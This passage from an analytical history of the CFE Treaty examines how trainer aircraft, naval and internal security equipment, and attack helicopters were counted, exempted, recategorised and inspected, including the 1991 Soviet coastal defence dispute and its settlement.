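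The exception for aiming equipment that forms part of the navigation system was the most obvious weakness. In a modern fighter, the same computer and display may be used for both navigation and aiming bombs. If the exception had applied to such an aircraft, a state could have left much of the aircraft's ability to aim weapons intact. The restriction to older models reduced this problem because their gunsights and weapon controls were mostly separate from the instruments the pilot needed to fly.

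A state could have rearmed a disarmed trainer, but less easily than it could have put seats back into an MT-LB. Mechanics would have needed the right control panels, sights and launchers, and would have had to replace missing lengths of cable and test the circuits. This might have taken a well-equipped workshop days or weeks per aircraft. The result would have been an old two-seat fighter with limited combat value. The state also still had to report its unarmed trainers and open them to inspection.

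### Why NATO did not use the procedure

All seven models are Soviet designs. According to the State Department, NATO states chose not to list any of their own aircraft because they generally taught pilots to fly a new fighter in two-seat versions of modern aircraft such as the F-16. These aircraft could also fight in a war, and NATO states considered them too valuable to disarm. The eastern trainers on the list were versions of older aircraft, better suited to training than to combat.

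Judging by the figures, a second reason may be that NATO was already below its ceiling, so disarming an F-16 would have weakened the alliance and freed room it did not need. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could keep one more modern single-seat fighter for every old trainer it removed from its count. Germany was a partial exception in NATO, because it may have acquired some of the listed trainers when it took over East Germany's air force.

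The exchange was therefore less one-sided than it appears from a list of seven Soviet aircraft. The eastern states could keep up to 550 trainers each, but only unarmed. NATO kept all its two-seat fighters fully armed, and these counted toward a ceiling that it had not reached.

### How many aircraft states reclassified

The number of aircraft that states reclassified is uncertain. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner, 1997) reports that the treaty's 30 parties had reduced their holdings by 2,096 combat aircraft by the November 1995 deadline. That total should include reclassified trainers, because the treaty treats reclassification as a form of reduction, but it is not broken down by method or country.

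If the Soviet Union's successors had together disarmed or certified 550 trainers, these would have made up about a quarter of the total. The real share may well have been smaller, because the Soviet Union negotiated the procedure when it expected to keep a very large air force. Its successors soon began to retire several of the listed types, and a country that no longer flew the Su-15, for example, had no use for an unarmed trainer version of it.

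Cost could have pushed governments towards either disarming trainers or destroying them. Wallner reports that destroying equipment by the treaty's methods was expensive, and that Belarus stopped its reductions for much of 1995 because of economic difficulties. A government that disarmed a trainer avoided the cost of cutting it up, but still had to remove the components and wiring and then pay to keep the aircraft flying.

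## Equipment excluded because of who held it

Some aircraft, tanks and armoured vehicles met a treaty definition in full but did not count towards the limits because they belonged to a navy, an interior ministry or a missile force. Governments could abuse these exclusions more easily than they could get around a weight or calibre threshold, because they could move a tank regiment to the navy with an order, without the welding needed to alter an MT-LB.

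### Land-based naval aircraft

The Soviet Union had reassigned about 500 land-based aircraft to naval units and wanted to leave them out of the count, arguing that the treaty did not apply to naval forces. According to FAS, the Soviet high command also saw these aircraft as a counterweight to those on NATO's carriers, which the treaty did not limit.

The comparison with carriers had some merit. An American carrier in the Norwegian Sea or the Mediterranean could launch dozens of aircraft at targets ashore, and NATO could add carriers without breaking any limit. But the Soviet naval aircraft flew from airfields inside the treaty area, and many could bomb an army as easily as a ship. NATO negotiators asked what would stop the Soviet Union from transferring more aircraft to its navy. They argued that naval markings on a fighter were little evidence that it would stay out of a land offensive.

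The political declaration that settled the dispute, FAS's *Declaration of the States Parties to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces* (1990), limited each state to 400 "permanently land-based combat naval aircraft" in the treaty area and each group of states to 430. The limits covered aircraft armed and equipped to engage targets at sea, on land or in the air, but not types designed for maritime patrol. The declaration did not limit carrier aircraft, because they were not permanently based on land.

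The Soviet Union could therefore keep 400 naval aircraft on top of its 5,150 other combat aircraft, an increase of nearly 8 percent. The other five eastern states could keep 30 between them. If the 500 reassigned aircraft were the only ones in the Soviet navy, it would have had to give up 100 or return them to the air force, where they would count toward the 5,150. According to FAS, the allowance in practice concerned only the Soviet Union, although the German navy also flew about 100 Tornado strike aircraft from land bases.

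The declaration was stricter about helicopters. No state would keep any permanently land-based attack helicopters in its naval forces within the area. The State Department's commentary, in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Declaration by the Government of the Federal Republic*, notes that this ban covered the US Marines and the Soviet naval infantry. The ban probably constrained both sides little, since neither had reached its helicopter ceiling and a state could keep such helicopters in its army or air force.

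The promises in the declaration on land-based naval aircraft were not legally binding. The drafters wrote that states "will" observe the limits, whereas the treaty uses "shall". The State Department conceded that the treaty's counting rule appeared to include all land-based combat aircraft, and relied on the declaration to show that the parties had meant to exclude those belonging to navies. If the Soviet Union had kept 600 of these naval aircraft, other governments could have accused it of breaking a promise, but it would have been harder to show that it had violated the treaty.

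### Article III and its seven exceptions

Under Article III, all equipment in the treaty area that meets a definition counts unless one of seven exceptions applies. Most of these depend on what is happening to the equipment, and only the exception for internal security forces depends on the kind of organisation that holds it.

| Equipment that did not count | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| In manufacture | Includes testing connected with manufacture |
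| Used for research and development | No other use |
| In historical collections | No special conditions |
| Decommissioned and awaiting disposal | At no more than eight sites in each state; no more than 250 pieces or 1 percent of the state's holdings, whichever is greater |
| Awaiting export, or under refurbishment for export | Away from the sites that states declared for inspection, or at no more than ten of them and clearly separate from other equipment |
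| Held by internal security forces | Armoured combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters only |
| In transit through the area | Coming from outside and going outside, within seven days |

The exception for decommissioned equipment let an army at its ceiling bring in new tanks before it had destroyed the old ones. A cap on the amount of exempt equipment prevented the army from building up a reserve of supposedly discarded weapons. For the Soviet Union, the cap was one percent of its declared holdings, or about 730 pieces of equipment.

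A state's use of any of the seven exceptions also had to be consistent with its "normal practices". In the State Department's example, which FAS reproduces, a state has for years used about 50 tanks exclusively for research and then claims the research exception for 500. Other governments could object even if all 500 were at a research centre. The extra 450 tanks would be more than a Soviet tank division normally had.

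The treaty does not say how large an increase is too large. If a state reported an unusually high number of exempt items in more than two successive annual exchanges, it had to explain why in the Joint Consultative Group, but only if another state asked. A state could therefore report 500 research tanks for two years before it could be required to explain them. The State Department held that the state claiming an exception bore the burden of proof, which would have helped other governments object sooner.

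Czechoslovakia soon tested the rule by declaring slightly over 5,500 pieces of equipment as awaiting export, according to answers the US administration gave senators in 1991 (FAS, *Additional Questions Asked by Senator Biden on the March Hearing*). Apart from sales to Syria, American officials knew of no firm contracts for this equipment. They doubted that Czechoslovakia normally exported on that scale, and they objected to arming Syria. The Czechoslovak government replied that it needed the money and would rather sell the weapons than destroy them.

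Czechoslovakia's declared holdings fell by about 5,000 pieces between November 1990 and the revised data of February 1991, and the export claim probably accounts for most of the fall. Czechoslovakia had to remove about 6,270 pieces to reach its national limits on the November figures, but only about 1,270 on the revised figures that Koulik and Kokoski give. American officials preferred to press the Czechoslovaks privately and hoped to avoid raising the matter formally in the Joint Consultative Group.

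The economic argument was understandable, and weapons shipped to Syria would have left Europe. But the exception had no deadline for completing a sale, so equipment without a buyer could have stayed in Czechoslovakia for years. That left the "normal practices" test as the main protection against a country holding weapons for export indefinitely.

### Internal security forces

Many European states have armed police or interior troops with armoured vehicles. The treaty exempts personnel carriers, infantry fighting vehicles, heavy armament combat vehicles and multi-purpose attack helicopters if they belong to organisations "designed and structured to perform in peacetime internal security functions". In the Soviet Union, these organisations included troops of the KGB and the interior ministry (MVD). France's paramilitary VBC-90 gun vehicles were exempt for the same reason.

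Tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and specialised attack helicopters counted even if an interior ministry owned them. This was sensible because police rarely need such weapons. An interior ministry with armoured personnel carriers but no tanks or artillery would also struggle to mount the kind of offensive the treaty was meant to prevent.

The treaty capped exemptions for infantry fighting vehicles, the most dangerous of the exempt ground vehicles that states had in large numbers. Each state could exempt up to 1,000, according to the State Department commentary in FAS's *Article IX*. If an interior ministry had 1,400, the 400 above the cap counted against the state's ordinary limits. No more than 600 of the exempt vehicles could be in the flank area, which for the Soviet Union included the Caucasus, where interior troops were dealing with ethnic conflicts.

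The treaty has no similar cap on personnel carriers. A government over its limit could have transferred a thousand of them from the army to the interior ministry and claimed that they no longer counted. It also had less to report, because states had to notify each other when they moved tanks, fighting vehicles, artillery, aircraft, attack helicopters or bridge-laying vehicles out of their conventional forces, but not when they moved personnel carriers.

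Other governments still had some grounds to object. A sudden transfer might not fit the state's normal practices, and the treaty bars internal security forces from acquiring more combat capability than their work needs. But inspectors could visit these forces only through challenge inspections, as *Inspections and Verification* notes, and a state could refuse those.

In 1991 the Soviet Union also moved some military units in the other direction, from the KGB to the Defence Ministry. FAS reproduces a table of Soviet holdings that leaves out these units' armoured vehicles because the units had belonged to the KGB in November 1990. The reason for exempting the vehicles no longer applied after the transfer.

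### The Soviet naval infantry and coastal defence dispute

The most serious dispute over ownership began on 18 November 1990, the day before the treaty was signed, when the 22 states exchanged data in Vienna. The Soviet Union had left out over 6,000 pieces of equipment, saying that they belonged to organisations the limits did not cover. It had moved three motor rifle divisions from the army to the navy and created a new naval branch, the coastal defence forces.

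In February 1991 the Soviet Union gave up part of the claim by agreeing to count equipment held by DOSAAF, a society that gave civilians military training, and the tanks and artillery of its internal security forces. Almost 5,500 pieces of equipment remained in dispute.

| Soviet organisation | Battle tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence forces | 813 | 972 | 846 |
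| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 |

The Strategic Rocket Forces operated the Soviet Union's land-based nuclear missiles and used armoured personnel carriers to guard them. The 18 civil defence vehicles were PT-76 light tanks, and FAS reports that Soviet officials never explained why they had left them out.

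The disputed equipment was less than 3 percent of everything the 22 states had declared, but it was larger relative to the Soviet limits. The Soviet limit for armoured combat vehicles was 20,000, the most the treaty allowed one country. With another 3,444 uncounted, the Soviet Union could have kept 17 percent more than its limit.

NATO governments worried even more about further exemptions. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum, printed with Woolsey's *Some Reasonable and Decent Fences* in the Senate's records, warned that the Soviet claim would set a precedent for exempting land-based naval units in general. If a government could choose which of its forces the treaty covered, it could evade any ceiling by reorganising its army.

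### Two readings of Article III

The Soviet government based its argument on the mandate for the talks, which had excluded naval forces. The defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, said that the navy's equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. The government also thought that the carriers of the Strategic Rocket Forces should count as internal security equipment.

The other 21 signatories read Article III more literally. It covers "all" equipment of the five kinds within the area, apart from listed exceptions, none of which mentions a navy. The mandate also gave the Soviet Union less support than it seemed to because, as the State Department explains in FAS's *Article XIV*, it excluded naval forces but included equipment permanently based on land, whichever service owned it. On this reading, the treaty covered a tank in a barracks near the coast, though it might not cover one on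 a landing ship.

The treaty's history also weakened the Soviet case. Negotiators had agreed that inspectors could visit naval infantry units only through challenge inspections, a rule that would have made little sense if the treaty did not apply to those units. They had also written a special declaration to exclude the navy's aircraft, which the Soviet Union would not have needed if naval ownership were enough to exclude equipment. The declaration's text covers only aircraft and helicopters, which weakens any argument a Soviet lawyer could have made that it confirmed a general principle about navies.

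The literal reading also suited the treaty's purpose better, because a motor rifle division can still attack on land after a transfer to the navy. Britain rejected the Soviet claim in Parliament in March 1991 (Hansard, 1991), and no other signatory supported it.

### The delay to ratification

Woolsey, the chief American negotiator, flew to Moscow in December 1990 to press the point. Yazov refused to consider any change, and Woolsey told him the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body", according to FAS. When the Soviet Union kept the main exclusions in its revised data of 14 February 1991, Secretary of State James Baker announced that President Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. Most other governments also waited. Czechoslovakia's parliament approved the treaty, but President Václav Havel was not expected to sign the ratification until the problem was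 solved.

American officials disagreed about the motive. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Pentagon officials mostly saw "plain old chiseling" by the Soviet military. Others suspected that the high command wanted to stop the treaty. The administration later told senators that it had seen signs of differences between Soviet military and civilian officials but that anything more would be speculation.

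In March the Soviet Union offered to count half of the disputed weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*. Washington did not accept the offer, which would have left fewer weapons uncounted but still allowed equipment to be excluded because of who held it. When the Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, asked Baker that month to reconsider, Baker replied that 22 countries had signed the treaty and "only one has changed the rules".

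The breakthrough came in late May, when President Gorbachev sent the chief of the Soviet general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* reports that Moiseyev had orders not to return without a solution. Baker and Bessmertnykh agreed on the outline in Lisbon on 1 June. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two powers were settling a dispute over a 22-nation treaty between themselves.

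### The binding statements of 14 June 1991

All 22 signatories met in Vienna on 14 June. The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) set out the Soviet obligations, and the other 21 states accepted them in statements of their own. These statements were legally binding, unlike the declaration on naval aircraft, and were to last as long as the treaty.

The Soviet Union agreed not to increase the equipment of its coastal defence forces and naval infantry above the November 1990 figures. It also promised that this equipment and its other holdings together would stay within its national limits, so moving tanks to the navy no longer allowed it to keep more of them. Its limit for tanks was 13,150, so if the navy kept 933 on land, the rest of the armed forces could have no more than 12,217.

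The Soviet Union also had to reduce its forces by 3,738 more pieces of equipment, the number its two naval branches held when the treaty was signed. The increase was modest for tanks but large for artillery. By Koulik and Kokoski's figures, the Soviet Union had previously needed to remove only 763 artillery pieces, and the statement added 1,080.

The terms were more lenient than those for ordinary reductions:

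- The Soviet Union could modify 753 MT-LBs into look-alikes instead of destroying them, which took care of a fifth of the additional reductions.
- It had to destroy or convert about half of the remaining 2,985 pieces inside the treaty area.
- It could move the other half east of the Urals if it destroyed or converted an equal number there.

Foreign inspectors had no right to watch the work east of the Urals. The Soviet Union only had to give advance notice and leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm the results.

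While the two delegations were comparing their texts, American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5. Soviet negotiators replied that destroying half a tank would be "absurd". They agreed to 467, according to the State Department's account in FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements by the Governments*.

The Strategic Rocket Forces kept their 1,701 personnel carriers outside the ceilings, under the exception for internal security forces. This stretched the wording of Article III, because a nuclear missile force is not designed for internal security, even if some of its soldiers are guards. American experts had a practical reason to accept it, because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became less stable. In return, the Soviet Union agreed not to increase the number of carriers or give these forces any other kind of treaty-limited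 equipment.

To prevent similar disputes, the Soviet Union also accepted that all land-based equipment in the five categories would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty, the statement or the declaration on naval aircraft provided otherwise. None of these exempted civil defence units, so their 18 light tanks counted.

The drafters described the naval equipment as "in the Treaty-limited categories" rather than "limited by the Treaty", so neither side had to admit that it had misread Article III. The Soviet Union could still maintain that only the statement limited its naval units, while the other signatories held that the treaty had always limited them. The difference could have mattered in a later dispute, because a breach of the statement was not necessarily a breach of the treaty. However, a serious breach of the statement could have given other states grounds to withdraw.

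The compromise restarted ratification, and Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July. After the Soviet Union broke up, coastal defence units caused a new problem in Ukraine, where Russia's Black Sea Fleet kept a coastal defence division and a marine brigade in Crimea. In 1995 these units had 271 tanks, 749 armoured vehicles and 208 artillery pieces. The Jamestown Foundation reported that this equipment officially counted as Ukraine's, although Russia controlled it and Ukrainian officials said they could not eliminate it.

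## Attack helicopters: the Mi-24 and the Mi-8

Armies flew the same helicopter models with and without missiles, much as air forces flew the same jets as fighters and trainers. The treaty counted every MiG-21 because of its type, whatever it was carrying, but it generally counted a Mi-8, the standard Soviet transport helicopter, only if that particular machine was equipped to use guided weapons.

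### Four classes of helicopter

The treaty's broadest term, "combat helicopter", covers any helicopter with weapons for engaging targets or equipment for some other military function, according to the definitions in the analysis that the White House sent to the Senate. A reconnaissance helicopter with no guns can therefore be a combat helicopter. The term excludes unarmed transport helicopters.

The treaty divides combat helicopters into attack helicopters, which count against the ceilings, and combat support helicopters, which do not. Attack helicopters are either specialised or multi-purpose. A specialised attack helicopter is "designed primarily to employ guided weapons". A multi-purpose attack helicopter can also use guided weapons but was designed for other military work as well, such as scouting or carrying troops.

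| Class | Examples from the 1990 list | Counted against the ceilings | Could leave the count without its guided weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised attack | Mi-24, Apache, Cobra | Yes | No |
| Multi-purpose attack | Lynx, Gazelle, Mi-8 with missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Combat support | Blackhawk, Mi-6, Mi-8 without missiles | No | Not applicable |
| Unarmed transport | Mi-26, Cougar | No | Not applicable |

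The number of soldiers a helicopter could carry did not affect whether the treaty limited it. Some NATO governments wanted to limit the Soviet Mi-26, which has room for about 80 soldiers, and called it "practically an armoured personnel carrier in the air", as Koulik and Kokoski report. They gave up partly because of the inspections this would have required. The Soviet Union kept Mi-26s throughout the country, and a few of them could have opened a site to inspectors even if it had no other limited equipment. The final list classes the Mi-26 as an unarmed transport, so states had to report it but could own as many as they liked.

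### Guided weapons and fire control

The treaty defines an attack helicopter as one that is equipped to use anti-armour, air-to-ground or air-to-air guided weapons and has an integrated fire control and aiming system for them. On most anti-tank helicopters of 1990, this system consisted of a magnifying sight, the gunner's controls and the electronics that steered the missile. The gunner kept the sight on the tank while the system sent corrections to the missile by wire or radio.

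Guns, cannons, unguided rockets and bombs do not make a helicopter count towards the treaty's limit on attack helicopters. The State Department described them as weapons for self-defence and "area suppression", which means firing at a whole area to keep defenders under cover. It did not explain why the treaty ignored them, but guided missiles are much more dangerous to tanks. A Mi-24's guided missiles could hit a tank from up to five kilometres away, while unguided rockets scatter too widely to be reliable at that distance. Soldiers can also mount a machine gun in the door of almost any transport helicopter, so a rule that counted guns could have covered thousands of transports.

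The focus on guided weapons may also explain why NATO declared far fewer attack helicopters in November 1990 than Britain had estimated in March.

The treaty's definition of an attack helicopter excludes some heavily armed helicopters. One version of the Mi-8 could carry 192 unguided rockets, a heavy machine gun and four anti-tank missiles. Without the missiles and their equipment, it could keep all the rockets and no longer count as an attack helicopter. A light helicopter with two small air-to-air missiles and a sight for them would count, even if the missiles were only for self-defence.

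Newer weapons have made guided and unguided rockets harder to distinguish. American forces now use a kit that adds laser guidance to ordinary 70 mm rockets, which still fit the same kind of launcher. If a soldier on the ground points the laser at the target, the helicopter needs little aiming equipment, so a government could argue that its helicopter met only the guided-weapons half of the definition.

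### The Mi-24

The Mi-24 is an armoured Soviet helicopter with anti-tank missiles, rockets and a gun. Unlike the American Apache, it also has a cabin for eight soldiers, so the Soviet Union could have argued that it was multi-purpose. Negotiators put it on the specialised list with the Apache, the American Cobra and the Italian Mangusta. Like the L-39 trainer, the Mi-24 appears in both the western and eastern halves of FAS's copy of the list.

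This decision ruled out two ways of taking Mi-24s off the count. Under the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* (1990), every version of a specialised type counts as specialised, and a state can recategorise only multi-purpose helicopters, so a Mi-24 still counted after an army removed its missiles. The exemption for internal security forces also excludes specialised attack helicopters. To reduce its Mi-24s, a state had to destroy them, put them on static display or use them on the ground for training.

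One exception let the Soviet Union exclude up to 100 Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters from the limit on attack helicopters if they were equipped for reconnaissance, spotting, or chemical, biological or radiological sampling. The Mi-24R collects soil samples to test for contamination. The Mi-24K carries a large camera and helps artillery crews find targets and correct their aim. Both versions have guns but normally no anti-tank missiles, so they arguably did not meet the general definition of an attack helicopter. They still needed an exception because the rule for specialised helicopters covers every version of a type, regardless of what that version can do.

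NATO opposed the exception because the Mi-24R and Mi-24K could be "converted to attack helicopters quickly", but it acknowledged that there were few of them. The concern was reasonable, since they had the same engines, armour and wings as other Mi-24s. The cap limited the risk, because any Mi-24R or Mi-24K beyond the first 100 counted as a specialised attack helicopter, whatever equipment it had. The Soviet Union also had to report the exempt helicopters, and inspectors could look inside them.

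The exception was small, but it mattered to the Soviet Union, which was close to its limit of 1,500 attack helicopters. According to Koulik and Kokoski, the Soviet Union declared 1,481 in its revised data of February 1991. If it also had 100 exempt helicopters, counting them would have put it 81 over the limit.

### How the successor states divided the 100

After the Soviet Union broke up, eight of its successor states met in Tashkent in May 1992 to divide the Soviet rights and obligations under the treaty. Their *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992) included a separate protocol on the exempt helicopters.

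| State | Exempt Mi-24R and Mi-24K | Limit for attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 50 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 18 | 330 |
| Belarus | 16 | 80 |
| Armenia | 4 | 50 |
| Azerbaijan | 4 | 50 |
| Georgia | 4 | 50 |
| Moldova | 4 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1,500 |

Belarus gained the most relative to its limit. Its 16 exempt helicopters let it keep 20 percent more than the 80 it was otherwise allowed, while the exemptions for Russia and Ukraine added less than 6 percent to theirs. A state could increase its share of the exempt helicopters only if others agreed and gave up the same number.

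In 1999 the parties tried to write these shares into the treaty. The *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* repeated the Tashkent figures and counted any excess above a country's share against its limit. The revised treaty never entered into force. SIPRI reports that NATO states refused to ratify it until Russia had withdrawn its remaining forces from Moldova and Georgia.

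### The Mi-8 and other types on two lists

The Mi-8 was designed to carry about 24 soldiers, and the Mi-17 is an improved version with stronger engines. If the treaty had counted every Mi-8 as an attack helicopter, ordinary transports would have used up much of the Soviet limit, but exempting them all would have let the Soviet Union arm any number of them with anti-tank missiles.

Negotiators therefore listed the Mi-8/Mi-17 as both a multi-purpose attack helicopter and a combat support helicopter. They did the same with the Italian A-109, the French Alouette III (and its Romanian version, the IAR-316), the German BO-105, the American OH-58 Kiowa and the British Wessex. They instead distinguished the two military versions of the French Fennec by model number, much as they had with the two Alpha Jets.

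A state with both attack and support versions of a type had to examine each helicopter for two sets of features:

- fittings made specifically for guided weapons, such as launchers and special hardpoints;
- integrated fire control and aiming systems for guided weapons, including the wiring.

A state had to count a helicopter as an attack helicopter if it had any of these features, and could declare it a support helicopter only if it had none. This rule was stricter than the treaty's definition, which required both guided weapons and a system to aim them. Under the rule, an Mi-8 with empty missile launchers and no sight still counted as an attack helicopter.

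If a state had only support versions of a type that was on both lists, a simpler rule let it declare them all as support helicopters without checking each one for leftover parts. That made sense for a country that had never bought missiles for its Mi-8s. But read literally, the two rules could classify identical helicopters differently. An Mi-8 with empty launchers and no sight would count as an attack helicopter in a country that also had missile-armed Mi-8s, but might not in a country that had none.

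A government could also lose the simpler rule by arming just one Mi-8 with guided missiles. It would then have both versions and have to apply the stricter test to its whole Mi-8 fleet.

The OH-58D Kiowa was harder to classify. The sight above its rotor had a laser that could guide missiles from other helicopters, but some OH-58Ds carried no missiles themselves. The United States had to count these if their sight was a fire control system "for guided weapons", but the protocol does not specify whether that phrase includes weapons on other helicopters.

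### Unarmed helicopters that counted

The rules could also classify an unarmed helicopter as an attack helicopter. France armed some of its Gazelles with anti-tank missiles, and negotiators listed the Gazelle only as a multi-purpose attack helicopter. The British Army flew its Gazelles mainly for observation and liaison, normally without weapons, but Britain could not use the simpler rule for support versions because that rule applied only to types on both the attack and support lists.

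France had Gazelles both with and without missiles, so on a literal reading it could declare the unarmed ones as support helicopters. Britain had no missile-armed Gazelles, so it had to count all of its own unless it certified them individually. This difference is hard to justify on military grounds.

Britain was still counting Gazelles as attack helicopters decades later. The UK government's *Vehicle Aircraft Holdings within the scope of the Conventional Armed Forces* (2017) lists 45 "Gazelle attack helicopters", down 64 percent since 2007, which implies there were about 125 then. Britain could have asked to take them off the count without removing any parts, but it had little reason to while it stayed within its limit.

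A state could also count unarmed helicopters as attack helicopters, although it did not have to. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Helicopter Recategorization* explains that "categorize" in the protocol means much the same as "declare", and that a state may declare a helicopter as an attack helicopter even if it cannot use guided weapons. The Netherlands seems to have done this. It declared 91 attack helicopters in 1991, several years before it acquired its first Apaches. Most or all of the 91 were probably Alouette IIIs and BO-105s used for observation and liaison. Figures for attack helicopters therefore do not show how many could destroy a tank.

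### Converting a multi-purpose helicopter

A state could recategorise any multi-purpose attack helicopter as a combat support helicopter. If the helicopter had none of the guided weapon features, the state only had to certify it. Otherwise, the state first had to convert the helicopter so that it could not use guided weapons, and then certify it.

Mechanics had to remove the launchers and any hardpoints made specifically for guided weapons. Much as with trainers, they could leave built-in and general-purpose hardpoints in place if they disabled any parts that worked only with guided weapons. They then had to remove all integrated fire control and aiming systems for guided weapons, and their wiring.

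Germany's PAH-1, for example, was a version of the BO-105 with six anti-tank missiles. To convert one, mechanics would have removed the missile tubes and their special mounts, the sight on the roof, the gunner's missile controls and the wires that connected them. The helicopter would then have been much like an ordinary BO-105.

Before converting the first helicopter of a type, a state had to send the other parties a diagram of the weapon system, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal. A state that declared both attack and support versions of a type had to provide this information when the treaty entered into force. Inspectors could then use it to tell the versions apart.

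Each helicopter also had to carry the manufacturer's original serial number, stamped permanently into a main structural part of the airframe. The State Department said this was to make inspection easier. Without it, a state could have certified one unarmed helicopter several times under different identities and kept armed helicopters of the same model off the count. A painted number or a riveted plate would have been much easier to move or replace.

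### Comparison with trainers

Unlike a reclassified trainer, which had to lose all its weapons, a converted helicopter could keep its machine guns, cannons, unguided rockets and bombs, including cluster bombs. It could also keep cameras and jamming equipment, which a trainer could not. This difference follows from the definitions, under which any weapon could make an aeroplane a combat aircraft but only guided weapons could make a helicopter an attack helicopter.

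The helicopter procedure also covered far more machines than the one for seven old Soviet trainer models. It applied to any multi-purpose attack helicopter, including future models, and the protocol set no cap on how many could be recategorized.

The protocol on helicopters, however, lacked two exceptions that applied to trainer aircraft. Mechanics could leave some weapon wiring in a trainer if they could not practicably remove it all, and they could keep aiming equipment that was part of the navigation system. The lack of the second exception could have caused difficulties with newer helicopters whose crews used the same displays for navigating and for aiming missiles.

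A state could probably have rearmed a converted helicopter more easily than a trainer. A state that still flew the attack version would have had the right sights and launchers in its stores, and mechanics and gunners who knew how to use them. The rearmed helicopter would also have been more useful in a war than an old two-seat fighter. The State Department noted as one safeguard that inspectors could look inside support helicopters of any type that states could recategorise.

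### How often states used the procedure

How many helicopters states recategorised is uncertain, but few states had to reduce their attack helicopters. In the revised data of February 1991, both groups were still well below their ceiling, with 1,594 attack helicopters in the NATO states and 1,662 in the eastern states.

Only three countries had more attack helicopters than their national limits allowed. By Koulik and Kokoski's figures, France was 66 over, Italy 26 and the Netherlands 22, a total of 114. All three owned multi-purpose types, so they could have recategorised some helicopters instead of destroying them. If the Netherlands' helicopters were unarmed, it may not have needed to convert any, because it could have certified 22 of them, or perhaps simply declared them as support helicopters.

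The break-up of the Soviet Union may have created other cases. Its successor states inherited many of the helicopters on their territory, and the numbers did not necessarily match the limits agreed at Tashkent. A state with too many missile-armed Mi-8s could have converted some and kept flying them as armed transports. A state with too many Mi-24s had to destroy the excess, transfer it to another country or find one of the few other permitted uses for it, because Mi-24s could not be converted in this way.

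## How certification was notified and inspected

To take a trainer or helicopter off its count, a state had to remove the weapons and also certify the aircraft, which meant telling every other party in advance, letting foreign inspectors look inside and waiting to see whether anyone objected. Suppose an air force in 1993 wanted to disarm and certify ten MiG-23Us, the two-seat trainer version of the Soviet MiG-23 fighter.

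The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reclassification of Specific Models or Versions* required each state to tell the others, by the time the treaty entered into force, how many trainers of each model it planned to disarm and how many it planned only to certify. Other governments could then see early whether the total would fit under the cap of 550. The helicopter protocol required no such forecast, presumably because it set no cap.

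### The 42-day information package

At least 42 days before mechanics disarmed the first MiG-23U, the government had to send the other parties:

- a block diagram of the main parts of the aircraft's weapon, electronic warfare and reconnaissance systems, with the function of each part and the connections between them;
- a description of the disarming process, including a list of the parts that mechanics would remove;
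- a photograph of each part in place, and another of the same spot after its removal.

The package covered a whole model of aircraft, so the government did not have to send another for the remaining nine. Photographs of the empty spaces were due 42 days before the official disarming began, so the government had to take the parts out of at least one aircraft before then.

According to the State Department commentary in FAS's *Article XXII*, the package was meant to let other governments judge beforehand whether the planned work was adequate, and to let inspectors know what to look for later. The protocol did not require anyone's approval for the work. If another government noticed that the list left out a panel for arming missiles, it could complain, but the air force could go ahead. A prudent air force would still have dealt with the complaint, because the same government could hold up the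 result at the end.

Even a trainer that needed no disarming required a package showing an armed aircraft of the same type. But the *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Categorisation of Combat Helicopters* required a package only before a conversion, or from a state that declared both attack and support versions of one type. Britain's Gazelles had no guided missiles, so Britain could apparently have certified them without sending a diagram. Inspectors would then have needed French photographs to see what a missile-armed Gazelle looked like.

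### Notice of the certification

The next notice was due at least 15 days before the certification itself. FAS's *Protocol on Inspection* lists what it had to contain:

- the site and its coordinates, the scheduled dates, and the number and model of the aircraft;
- the manufacturer's serial number of each aircraft;
- the unit each aircraft came from and the unit it would join afterwards;
- the border crossing or airport that inspectors should use, and the latest time they could arrive.

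The entry on future units was useful well after the certification, because it told other governments where to look for the aircraft later.

A government that wanted to inspect a certification had to give at least 96 hours' notice before its team arrived in the country, compared with 36 hours for a visit to an ordinary military unit. Surprise had no value at a certification because the host had already chosen the place and date, so the longer notice hardly disadvantaged inspectors.

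The team could have up to nine inspectors, who could split into three groups and spend two days at the site. The host did not have to accept more than one team at a time. Because a team could include people from several countries, governments interested in the same aircraft had a reason to pool their inspectors.

The host could not refuse the visit or count it against its inspection quota, the number of ordinary visits it had to accept in a given period. If these visits had counted, a state could have used up much of its quota by certifying aircraft a few at a time and inviting inspectors to each session.

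### What inspectors could see

Inspectors had the right to enter the cockpit and the rest of the interior, look around and check the serial number. They could also ask the escorts to remove any access panel covering a place where mechanics had taken out parts or wiring. The host could not refuse either request.

An inspector examining a MiG-23U could use the photographs to find the empty gunsight mount, and have a panel opened to see whether the cables behind it were gone or cut. The inspector could then check the aircraft's serial number against the one in the notice. Unlike the helicopter protocol, the trainer protocol did not require a stamped number, so a trainer's number might have been on a plate that mechanics could move to another aircraft.

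The check was almost entirely visual. Inspectors could bring torches, tape measures, binoculars, cameras and laptop computers, but needed the host's approval for other equipment. They could not insist on using an electrical tester to find out whether a circuit still worked.

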